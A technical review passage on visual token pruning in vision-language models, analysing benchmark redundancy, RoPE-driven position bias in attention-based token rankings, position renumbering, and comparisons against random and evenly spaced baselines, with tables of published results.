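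Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose developers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. The number removed overstates how many questions can be answered without the image, because with four options per question, three models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer 58% of the time. Still, each model answered between 45% and 50% of the questions correctly without the image, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

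The problem also varies widely by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), access to the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one domain and by 77 in another. An average over many benchmarks can therefore combine tests that measure the effect of pruning with tests that barely detect it.

### Shrinking the picture instead

Researchers can find questions that need the image but little detail by giving the model a smaller version of the picture. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this simple method with FastV and three other ways of reducing image tokens. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, which has dynamic resolution, because a fixed-resolution model such as LLaVA-1.5 would scale the smaller picture back up.

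To remove a share C of the tokens, the image's width and height were each divided by D, where 1/D² = 1 − C, so removing 75% of the tokens means halving both sides. The table compares shrinking the image against FastV and VisionZip, which selects tokens by attention inside the vision encoder and merges the rest.

| Benchmark | All tokens | Shrunk, 25% left | FastV, 25% left | VisionZip, 25% left | Shrunk, 11% left | FastV, 11% left | VisionZip, 11% left |
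|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| MMStar | 57.1 | 50.1 | 44.6 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| OCRBench (text reading) | 80.7 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 81.6 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 24.8 | 32.9 | 48.4 |

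With a quarter of the tokens left, shrinking the images preserved 91.0% of the original performance on average over eight benchmarks, while FastV preserved 83.2% and no other method more than 84.9%. Shrinking discards fine detail everywhere, so the questions that models still answer correctly evidently didn't depend on it. On ChartQA, where small labels and numbers matter, the order reversed at the higher ratio, and VisionZip scored almost twice as high as shrinking.

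Easy questions may not fully explain why shrinking the image works so well. A small image is also an ordinary input for Qwen2-VL, whereas its decoder was probably never trained on sets of tokens with gaps. That could help explain why shrinking also wins on OCRBench, even though reading text depends on detail.

Liao and colleagues then sorted the questions that the model answered correctly at full resolution into "simple" ones, which it still got right with the shrunken image, and "difficult" ones, which it did not. With 75% of the tokens removed, FastV averaged 85.3% on the simple questions and 51.1% on the difficult ones. Liao and colleagues propose testing pruning methods on the difficult group alone, which they call VTC-Bench.

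On VTC-Bench, all the specialized methods beat shrinking the image, which Liao and colleagues present as a reversal of the ranking. They selected the difficult questions because shrinking failed on them, so shrinking scores exactly 0% and even random guessing would beat it. These questions are useful for comparing the other methods with each other, but they can't show that those methods are better than shrinking.

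LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 65.0 on MMBench with the image and 19.5 without it. Its score stays stable when all image tokens are removed at layer 16, which shows that image information had already reached the text tokens. But Qwen2-VL scores almost as well on MMBench with a much smaller image, so the stable score gives little reason to think that the text tokens also held the fine detail.

The pattern persists in recent models. *Glance, then Select* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 14 benchmarks with only 5% of the image tokens. Shrinking the images retained 72.7% of the full performance. The best training-free pruning method retained 71.3%. This method, DivPrune, selects tokens that differ from one another and ignores the question.

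The losses were again concentrated in a few kinds of task. With DivPrune, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 51.3 to 46.3 on MMMU and from 94.6 to 32.1 on the document test DocVQA. The score of Google's Gemma 4 E4B fell from 46.9 to 42.9 on MMMU and from 88.3 to 14.7 on DocVQA. So the contrast that Endo and colleagues found in a model from the LLaVA-1.5 generation also appears in two newer families, with another pruning method and other tasks.

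### What a test of redundancy must contain

If people mostly ask simple questions, such as what animal is in a photo, then a benchmark full of such questions represents real use, and deleting most image tokens saves computation with little loss of accuracy. Real users asked the questions in VizWiz, and FastV lost only 5.1% on it. But VizWiz is a weak test of how much visual detail users need, because it is also one of the two benchmarks on which Endo and colleagues' model did comparatively well with no image.

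Even if the reply is right about everyday use, that is a reason to shrink the image rather than prune its tokens in the decoder. Shrinking also reduces the work of the vision encoder, which Wang and colleagues found took 2.64 of the 4.03 seconds before the first answer token on very large images. Users also photograph receipts, forms and timetables. If a model handles animals well but fails on documents, its image tokens are redundant only for some questions.

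Users may also ask several questions about one image, so *How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) defines a good selection of tokens as one that supports many different questions about the same image. This standard is stricter than FastV's, which allows a different selection for each question. In a photo of a shop window, the shop's name might need ten tokens and the opening hours another ten, and a selection made for a question about the name could lose the opening hours.

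A test of redundancy therefore needs questions that the full model answers correctly with the original image but gets wrong both without the image and with a much smaller copy of the image. The answers should be hard to guess, such as a number, a line of text or a set of coordinates. The relevant details should be spread across the whole image, and each image should have several questions about different places. Because small changes to the input can flip a borderline answer, researchers should repeat the runs before classifying a question as difficult.

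A benchmark can use very large images and still be undemanding. On HR-Bench 4K, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell only from 78.0 to 73.4 when DivPrune kept 5% of the image tokens. The encoder cuts each of these images into about 50,000 patches. If the connector merges them in blocks of four, as in Qwen3-VL, 5% is roughly 600 tokens, more than LLaVA-1.5 uses for a whole image.

A low score on a demanding test may also reflect a poor choice of tokens. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict which parts of an image matter for a given question, and used it to guide the selection without changing the model. With the same 5% of the tokens, Qwen3.5-4B's DocVQA score rose from 32.1 to 71.9, which recovers almost two-thirds of the loss. (Of the 1,284 DocVQA test images, 105 overlapped with the network's training data.)

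Cho and colleagues searched directly for better selections of tokens. For each image, they had another AI model write about 34 practice questions, then built a set of tokens by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the answers to a random sample of those questions. The search took about half an hour per image on a data-centre processor, far too long for ordinary use. On separate benchmark questions, these selections clearly beat existing pruning methods in both Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. The gains were especially large on documents, charts, infographics and diagrams, the kinds of image on which ordinary pruning looks worst.

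## Position effects in the attention scores used to rank image tokens

FastV's performance collapsed on localization tasks partly because its ranking kept mostly tokens from the bottom of the image. It tends to keep these tokens whatever the question, because the attention scores depend on a token's position in the sequence as well as its content.

### Two versions of the ranking

Chen and colleagues describe FastV as ranking image tokens by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, but according to Endo and colleagues, FastV in practice uses only the attention from the last text token.

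These two criteria can order the tokens very differently because a token can receive attention only from later ones. For example, a sequence might have 35 system-prompt tokens, 576 image tokens and 30 question tokens, with every token spreading its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The last text token's attention would then give every image token the same score. The average attention from all other tokens would give the first image token a score about 60 times as high as the last one's, since 605 later tokens can attend to the first and only 30 to the last.

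Averaging attention over all tokens thus shifts the ranking towards the top of the image. The bias towards the bottom appears when the ranking uses attention from text, as it does in most later papers' implementations of FastV.

### Why nearby tokens tend to score higher

RoPE treats a query or key with d numbers as d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the dot product after rotation is

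q·k = Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos((m − n)θᵢ + φᵢ), with θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d)

Here |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the i-th pairs, and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each attention head has d = 128, which gives 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, and the slowest turns by one radian about every 8,700 positions.

If the query and key point the same way, every φᵢ is zero, so every cosine is 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the cosines of the faster-rotating pairs drop first, and some turn negative and cancel others. The sum shrinks, though not smoothly.

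On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 by 24 patches, the patch in row r and column c has index 24(r − 1) + c. If 24 text tokens follow the image, the last of them is this far from each corner:

| Corner | Index | Distance from the last text token |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 599 |
| Top right | 24 | 576 |
| Bottom left | 553 | 47 |
| Bottom right | 576 | 24 |

Suppose the top-right and bottom-right patches have identical keys that match the query perfectly, with all pairs equally long. The formula then gives 59% of the maximum score for the bottom patch, at distance 24, and 23% for the top patch, at distance 576. If the maximum is 4 after division by √d, the scores are about 2.36 and 0.94. After the softmax, the bottom patch receives about four times (e^1.42) as much attention as the top patch.

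Deleting 75% of the tokens leaves 144, enough to fill six rows. If distance alone decided the ranking, the bottom six rows would survive, and the average surviving token would lie 87.5% of the way down the image. Without any position effect, that average would be about 50% if the relevant content were spread evenly.

Trained models tend to show this decay, but it does not follow from the formula alone. For some values of the angles φᵢ, the score peaks at a distance of 500. *ID-Align* (2025) points out that the usual mathematical bound on the decay is not tight, and cites work in which Barbero and colleagues argue that RoPE does not have this property at all. We therefore need measurements to tell whether a given model favours nearby image tokens.

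### The bias in LLaVA-type models

With K = 3 and R = 75%, Endo and colleagues found that the surviving tokens lay on average 80.7% of the way down the image, close to the 87.5% limit. The bias shrank when they pruned after layer 8, 16 or 24, and the surviving tokens increasingly clustered around the object in the question.

A worse ranking in early layers may also explain why Xing and colleagues found that deleting tokens early does more damage. They had concluded that the image is less redundant in those layers. Endo and colleagues compared the tokens chosen after layer 3 with those chosen after layer 8, using a ranking without RoPE. In each run, the decoder received only the chosen tokens, from its first layer on. The RefCOCO score was 16.3 with the layer-3 choice and 29.8 with the layer-8 choice. Both runs deleted the same share of tokens at the same point, so the difference must come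 from which tokens were chosen.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, found the same bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. It appeared in the first layer and weakened after about the tenth. They also divided the image tokens into quarters by position and kept one quarter at a time. In the early layers, tokens from the middle of the image gave the best scores, although those at the bottom received the most attention.

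*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias by fitting the curve μe^(σx) to the average attention, where x runs from 0 for the first image token to 1 for the last. For FastV on VQAv2, σ was 0.91, so the last token received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. Fitting the curve to how often tokens survived pruning gave a σ of 2.56, so the last token survived about 13 times as often as the first. The tilt is stronger in selection than in attention because pruning keeps only the highest-ranked tokens. PyramidDrop, SparseVLM and HiMAP showed similar tilts, even though SparseVLM averages attention over several selected text tokens.

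Padding causes part of the problem. The software for LLaVA-1.5 pads non-square images to a square, and Zhao and colleagues found that tokens from the blank strips receive inflated attention, much like the attention sinks in the system prompt. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised FastV's average on three benchmarks from 62.0 to 64.2. Correcting for position alone gave 64.0, and doing both gave 64.6. The two corrections overlap considerably, perhaps because a wide image has a blank strip at the bottom.

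In *PosPrune*, Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the model's architecture rather than the task. They subtracted the attention in layer 20 from that in layer 2 and averaged the difference over hundreds of examples. The curves for MME and POPE nearly coincided, but both benchmarks ask yes/no questions, so the comparison covers a narrow range of tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that σ for FastV's attention varied from 0.70 on ScienceQA to 0.96 on POPE, which suggests that the bias is mostly stable, with some influence from the data.

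### Ranking without RoPE

If RoPE causes the bias, ranking the tokens without the rotation should help. Endo and colleagues removed RoPE from the ranking but kept it in the decoder. The average localization score rose from 5.9 to 16.7 when they pruned after layer 3 and from 23.3 to 27.3 when they pruned after layer 8, compared with 53.2 without pruning. The TextVQA score rose from 31.8 to 41.6 with pruning after layer 3. With the combined SigLIP and DINOv2 encoder, localization rose from 27.2 to 37.2.

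Endo and colleagues omitted RoPE only from one extra calculation per pruning step, and the decoder itself still ran with it. Pathak and Han (2026) object in *ASAP* that removing RoPE deprives the model of position information and harms its spatial reasoning, but this would apply only if the decoder ran without RoPE. A better objection is that the decoder learned its queries and keys with RoPE, so multiplying them without it may not measure relevance well.

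Zhao and colleagues tried the same fix on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens left, and FastV's average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. Scores rose on POPE and TextVQA but fell on VQAv2 and MMBench. Zhang and colleagues used a related method, giving all image tokens the same position when computing the ranking. Scores improved on every benchmark they tried, but random pruning still scored higher on some, including POPE.

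The results are mixed partly because the large gains were in localization, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested. Still, the results show that removing the position effect does not make early text attention a reliable guide to which image tokens to keep. Zhang and colleagues found that this attention is spread thinly over many tokens, with or without position information, so small differences determine which ones are kept.

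### Correcting the scores

Zhao and colleagues kept RoPE in the ranking and divided each score by the fitted curve, so a token ranks highly only if it receives more attention than is usual for its position. They also set the scores of padding tokens to zero. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks with 128 image tokens left.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 7B, corrected | LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 13B, corrected |
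|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 59.6 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| PyramidDrop | 60.5 | 61.6 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| SparseVLM | 62.0 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| HiMAP | 59.0 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| TokenCarve | 61.5 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| iLLaVA | 59.7 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| No pruning | 63.1 | – | 66.0 | – |

For FastV on the 7B model, the correction recovered 2.9 of the 3.5 points lost to pruning. Most of the loss on these benchmarks therefore came from the ranking, which supports the removal claim for LLaVA-1.5 when the ranking is corrected. The largest gain was on POPE, where the score rose from 72.0 to 83.1. On TextVQA, the correction added 1.3 points when FastV pruned after layer 1 but only 0.1 after layer 16, which is consistent with a bias that fades with depth.

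PosPrune subtracts a fitted curve from the attention scores instead of dividing the scores by such a curve. With 72 image tokens left, this step raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME score from 1,746 to 1,792, slightly above the unpruned model's 1,785. But Wang, Li and colleagues had fitted the curve to 800 examples from MME itself. The gain was 0.4 points on ScienceQA, where the image matters little.

Pathak and Han change the attention step itself so that image tokens can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones, with more weight on those that already receive much attention. Their full method, which also merges similar tokens, kept 99.02% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's performance with about a fifth of the computation.

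### Ranking by attention between image tokens

Another way to avoid the bias is to rank the patches without using the text. CLIP's encoder has an extra token that summarizes the whole picture, and its attention to the patches does not depend on causal order or distance from the question. This attention is also more concentrated. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 20% of patches receive about 80% of it. Their method, VisPruner, keeps the highest-scoring patches and adds others that differ from one another to avoid losing the background.

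| Image tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B | VisPruner, relative score | FastV, relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.6% | 85.4% |
| 64 | 96.6% | 75.9% |
| 32 | 91.5% | 64.1% |

The comparison probably exaggerates VisPruner's advantage over FastV. With 128 image tokens left, Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 52.9 for FastV, but Zhao and colleagues report 59.6 for the same model, benchmarks and number of tokens. The corrected FastV reaches 62.5 and VisPruner 62.4, so correcting the text-based ranking may work as well as replacing it.

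Attention between image tokens inside the decoder can also be used to rank them. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) substituted it for text attention in PyramidDrop and changed nothing else. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this scored higher than text attention on all four benchmarks with 192 tokens left, and its lead generally grew as fewer tokens remained. These scores still come from a causal decoder, so early image tokens can receive attention from more tokens than late ones can.

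None of these image-only rankings depends on the question, so a small sign in the background ranks equally low whether the user asks about the sign or the person in front of it.

### Which position numbers the surviving tokens keep

In tests by Endo and colleagues, FasterVLM and VisionZip, which both rank tokens by the encoder's attention, scored only 5.7 and 8.5 on localization. Endo and colleagues suspect that the numbering of the surviving tokens caused the low scores. After pruning, tokens can keep their original position numbers or be renumbered consecutively. Suppose patches 53 and 461 survive and everything between them is deleted. With the original numbers, the decoder still places them 408 positions apart, in the same column. After renumbering, they have consecutive positions, like horizontal neighbours.

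Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared the two options on RefCOCO. They kept 128 of 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25% in InternVL3.5-8B.

| Model | Pruning method | Renumbered | Original numbers | No pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FastV | 1.0 | 7.1 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DivPrune | 4.2 | 38.6 | 55.0 |
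| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CDPruner | 5.4 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | FastV | 29.2 | 72.8 | 84.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | DivPrune | 18.0 | 65.7 | 84.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | CDPruner | 20.2 | 64.0 | 84.9 |

For DivPrune and CDPruner, renumbering the tokens caused most of the collapse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tokens they kept contained enough information to locate many objects, but the decoder no longer had the tokens' original positions in the image. FastV fails on LLaVA-1.5-7B even with the original position numbers, which suggests that its choice of tokens is the problem.

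Keeping the original position numbers leaves the surviving tokens further from the text, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B they then receive less attention than after renumbering. With CDPruner, the score on MME's perception questions was 1,151 with the original numbers, compared with 1,340 after renumbering. Wang, Ni and colleagues kept the benefits of both methods by using the original numbers only in layers 7 to 21, where localization depends on them. CDPruner then scored 45.1 on RefCOCO and 1,400 on MME. The corresponding range in InternVL3.5-8B was layers 4 to 26 of 36.

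### Qwen and InternVL

The distances between text and image tokens are much shorter in a Qwen model, because each image token has separate height and width position numbers and text numbering resumes just after the largest number in the image. For a 24 by 24 grid of image tokens followed by 24 text tokens, the last text token is 24 steps from the bottom row and 47 from the top row, compared with up to 599 in LLaVA-1.5. If distance under RoPE is the main cause of the bias, the preference for the bottom should be much weaker in Qwen models, with a similar slight preference for the right-hand side. If a strong preference for the bottom remains, the causal order or the decoder's training is a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the bias to training on text, and think changes to RoPE cannot fully remove it.

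None of the studies discussed here reports which parts of the image the tokens FastV keeps come from in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or a recent InternVL model. The closest evidence comes from PosPrune, which kept 97.8% of the original performance on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 94.4% for FastV. However, Wang, Li and colleagues measured the position bias, and the effect of correcting it, only on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

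In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy depends on a picture's position in unpruned models. They placed a picture in each cell of a three-by-three grid in turn, filled the other eight cells with unrelated pictures, and asked whether any of the nine matched a caption. The table averages their results over the top and bottom rows.

| Model | Matching picture in top row | Matching picture in bottom row |
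|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Mistral decoder) | 75.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3 | 84.2 |

Accuracy did not fall with distance from the question, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that RoPE's decay explains the differences. The ranking could still be biased, because an unpruned model can use a picture at the top of the grid in later layers even if the last text token gives it little attention in layer 2. Also, one grid always contained a match, so "yes" was always the right answer, and the test partly measures a model's tendency to answer "yes".

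The argument for a position bias in InternVL is based on sequence length. *CoMemo* (2025) notes that tiling can raise the number of image tokens in InternVL2 from 256 to 1,792, and argues that the greater distances under RoPE weaken the image's influence on the answer. Yet with the original position numbers, FastV kept 86% of InternVL3.5-8B's RefCOCO score, compared with 13% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Either the bias is weaker in InternVL3.5 or it does less harm there. Less harm is plausible because InternVL places the overview of the whole picture after the crops, so a ranking that favours late tokens would keep much of the overview, which covers the top of the image as well as the bottom.

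## Random and evenly spaced selection as baselines

Correcting the position bias improves FastV's scores, but beating a biased ranking does not show that attention finds the important tokens. For that, attention has to beat a selection made without it. Four simple baselines help to separate the possible explanations:

- Random pruning keeps the same number of tokens but picks them by chance. If it scores as well as attention, the tokens may well be redundant, but attention is not finding the ones that matter.
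- Pooling averages neighbouring tokens, so every part of the image contributes.
- Windowed selection keeps the most attended tokens within each small region. It still uses attention but spreads the choice evenly over the image.
- Reversed selection keeps the least attended tokens. If it does worse than chance, the ranking contains at least some information about which tokens are useless.

### Attention against chance in LLaVA-1.5

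Chen and colleagues were the first to compare their FastV ranking with random pruning, using a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with half of the image tokens deleted after layer 2. Random pruning lowered scores by 0.8 points on Nocaps, 0.3 on A-OKVQA, 0.3 on MMMU and 1.9 on Flickr30k. FastV scored 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than random pruning, which they took as support for its ranking. But random pruning's losses were small, which means that almost any half of the tokens is enough at this ratio. On three of the four tasks, random pruning even beat a model trained from the start with pooling that halved the number of image tokens.

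At higher pruning ratios, random selection overtakes attention-based selection. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the baselines with FastV and SparseVLM on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that random pruning and pooling did better on nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks. The table gives relative scores averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Selection | 144 tokens left (75% deleted) | 64 tokens left (88.9% deleted) |
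|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Windowed FastV | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Reversed FastV | 70.8% | 61.8% |

A ranking unrelated to the image would do about as well as random selection. FastV did clearly worse, so it must systematically select a poor set of tokens. Reversed FastV did worse still, so the ranking does contain some information about which tokens are useful. Tokens from either end of the ranking do worse than a random sample of all tokens, probably because each end is a narrow selection of similar or neighbouring tokens.

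Wen and colleagues blame the position bias. The results of windowed selection support this explanation, since it recovered 3.4 points with 144 tokens left and 9.0 points with 64, but it still scored slightly below random pruning. Once the tokens were spread evenly, choosing the most attended ones in each window had no visible advantage over choosing at random.

FastV's deficit against random pruning depends heavily on one benchmark, the Chinese version of MMBench, where FastV scored 42.1 and random pruning scored 54.1 with 144 tokens. Without that benchmark, the gap between their average relative scores shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.0. FastV's loss to random pruning also conflicts with the report by Suo and colleagues that selecting tokens by attention beats random selection on the same model with 10 to 30% of the tokens left. The two groups may have ranked tokens differently, since Wen and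 colleagues used attention from the last text token only.

### Three model families

The broadest comparison is UniPruneBench, which Peng, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* It covers ten methods, including random pruning, and ten datasets, from general questions to text reading, mathematics and instruction following, though not every method ran on every model. The five models are LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

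On LLaVA-1.5-7B, random pruning beat seven of the eight other methods at a pruning ratio of 66.7% and six at 77.8%. Hybrid methods, which prune at several stages, scored best at both ratios. But at 88.9%, five methods beat random pruning, and DivPrune scored best.

The Chinese MMBench also strongly affects these averages. With 192 tokens left, DivPrune scored 12.3 on it in UniPruneBench but 56.2 in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The unpruned scores were 43.5 and 58.1, respectively, so the model or the scoring must have differed between the two studies. The LLaVA average covers only seven benchmarks, so a 30-point drop on one lowers it by more than 4 points. The LLaVA ranking is therefore weak evidence against the methods that lost.

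The scores for the other two families look more reliable. The table shows averages with 88.9% of the image tokens deleted, across nine datasets for InternVL3 and ten for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Method | Where it deletes tokens | InternVL3-1B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 60.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| DivPrune | Before the decoder | 52.1 | 64.0 | 52.9 |
| GPrune | Before the decoder | 50.9 | 63.3 | 44.8 |
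| Random | Before the decoder | 50.0 | 60.7 | 50.1 |
| FastV | After layer 2 | 45.1 | 62.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | After layer 2 | 43.6 | 60.6 | 49.2 |

DivPrune beat random pruning on all three models. FastV and GPrune, which passes importance scores between similar tokens, beat it on InternVL3 but scored about 5 points below it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OCRBench, a dataset used only for Qwen, does not explain the reversal, since without it FastV and GPrune still trail random pruning by 4.4 and 4.1 points. FitPrune, which is designed to change the attention pattern as little as possible, fell far below random pruning on both InternVL3 models. DART, which deletes tokens that resemble a few chosen "pivot" tokens, scored 51.0 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, slightly better than random pruning.

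FastV's lead on InternVL3-8B may again come from the overview that follows the crops, but Peng and colleagues did not test this. GPrune's lead on that model is less reliable, because much of it comes from a score of 88.7 on the instruction-following test MIA-Bench, where the unpruned model scored 72.2. Without that test, GPrune's lead over random pruning before the decoder drops from 2.6 points to 1.6.

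On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FastV still did worse than random selection, even though shorter distances between image and text should weaken the position bias. Either some bias remains or early attention gives unhelpful tokens high scores for another reason. But *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* by Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) reports that FastV kept 99.1% of the same model's performance on four benchmarks, and DivPrune 98.2%. Both methods kept 512 of 1,296 tokens, a milder cut than any in UniPruneBench.

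A random baseline should delete tokens at the same place as the method under test, as results from the smallest model show. On MMBench, InternVL3-1B scored 58.7 after random pruning before the decoder and 17.1 after random pruning at layer 2. FastV, also pruning at layer 2, scored 19.7. Guessing among four options would give about 25, so pruning at layer 2 seems to have broken the model's answers regardless of which tokens were removed. The 8B model scored 72.0 with random pruning at either place.

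### The comparison layer by layer

UniPruneBench prunes inside the decoder only at layer 2. Wu and colleagues instead compared methods with chance at many layers, using a measure of each token's "information". For image token k at layer i, they delete all other image tokens and record the probability of the correct first answer token. They then delete token k as well and take the difference:

Iᵢ(k) = p(correct answer | only image token k) − p(correct answer | no image tokens)

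The sum of these values over the tokens a method keeps measures how much the method has preserved. Wu and colleagues calculated this sum for DivPrune, DART, FastV, SparseVLM and SGL, which ranks tokens by a smaller model's attention. They used 200 MME questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1,000 questions from each benchmark for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model and benchmark | Lead over random starts to shrink | No lead left |
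|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MME | After layer 10 of 32 | Layer 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MME | Layer 7 of 28 | Layer 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextVQA | Layer 21 of 28 | Layer 27 |

The crossover comes less than halfway through LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it comes three-quarters of the way through, or at the end when the task is reading text. Accuracy follows a similar pattern, with random pruning competitive on Qwen from layer 21 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA. After the crossover, individual image tokens contribute so little that it hardly matters which ones are kept.

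In layers 1 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the designed methods preserved more information than random selection, and the diversity-based ones, DivPrune and DART, preserved the most. This seems to contradict FastV's poor accuracy after layer 2. One likely reason is that the measure scores each token separately. Ten nearly identical patches of a dog's fur would each count in full, although nine add almost nothing to the first.

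Wu and colleagues also turned the finding into a method that selects tokens by a designed criterion in an early layer and prunes them at random in a late one. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, this raised DivPrune's MMBench score on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 54.6 to 61.3. The gain came from keeping more tokens in the earlier layers, not from random selection itself. Because the combined method deleted more tokens after layer 20, it could keep 17% of them until then, compared with 11% for DivPrune alone.

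### Why covering the whole image works

Random pruning samples every region in proportion to its area. If it keeps 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, at least one token remains 91% of the time for an object that fills 20 patches, but only 21% of the time for a detail that fills two. Because patches exchange information in the vision encoder, one remaining token may be enough to recognize a large object, and many popular benchmarks require only that.

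DivPrune covers the image more deliberately. As Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) define it in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, it looks for the set S of m tokens whose two most similar members are as different as possible:

S* = argmax over |S| = m of min d(vᵢ, vⱼ), for distinct tokens i and j in S

Here d is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so DivPrune builds a set step by step, always adding the token furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set.

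This procedure also limits the damage from deletion by keeping a token near each one it deletes. If the last token added was at distance r from the set, every deleted token lies within r of some kept token, because otherwise DivPrune would have picked that token instead. Li, Zhan and colleagues, in *Why 1 + 1 < 1 in Visual Token Pruning*, derive a bound on the pruning error from a closely related quantity, the Hausdorff distance. Because the kept tokens are a subset of the originals, this is the largest distance from any original token to its nearest kept token. They also show that, with a fixed number of tokens, covering the image well leaves fewer for whatever the question asks about.

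DivPrune selects a more varied set of tokens than VisPruner and VisionZip, which rely mainly on the encoder's attention. In *AgilePruner*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of the surviving tokens, which is roughly the number of independent directions their vectors use. With 64 tokens on POPE, the effective rank was 21.8 for DivPrune, 14.4 for VisPruner and 14.0 for VisionZip.

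Kim and colleagues examined which kinds of token each method discards in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many of the model's image tokens are "dead", meaning nearly identical to each other and across images, and others are attention sinks. DivPrune removes more of both kinds, whereas FastV and DART tend to keep the sinks. But removing more of these tokens did not reliably raise scores, and protecting dead tokens from pruning sometimes helped, so variety alone does not fully explain DivPrune's results.

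Broad coverage has a drawback when the model writes descriptions. Baek and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption images with 64 image tokens left and used the CHAIR metrics to count objects it mentioned that were not in the image.

| Selection | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | 51.0% | 78.7% |
| DivPrune | 57.4% | 76.4% |
| FasterVLM (encoder attention) | 45.4% | 69.3% |

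With DivPrune, the model mentioned more of the real objects but also invented more. Replacing three-quarters of DivPrune's tokens with highly attended ones lowered the share of captions with an invented object to 45.2%, but also lowered the share of real objects mentioned to 70.5%. Baek and colleagues found that selecting tokens by attention works better on simple images, where a few patches hold the relevant content, and that selecting for diversity works better on complex ones.

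### Where the choice of tokens matters

The difference between good selection and random selection is clearest when few tokens are kept. The next table compares random pruning results from Wen and colleagues with results for two methods from Song and colleagues, all on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens left. The two studies report identical unpruned scores on these benchmarks, though they may have deleted tokens at different points in the model. CoRePruner, which Song and colleagues propose, selects tokens by combining diversity, relevance to the question and attention that stays stable when the image changes slightly.

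| Benchmark | All tokens | Random | DivPrune | CoRePruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GQA | 61.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| MMBench | 64.7 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 48.2 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 70.4 | 85.8 | 87.6 |

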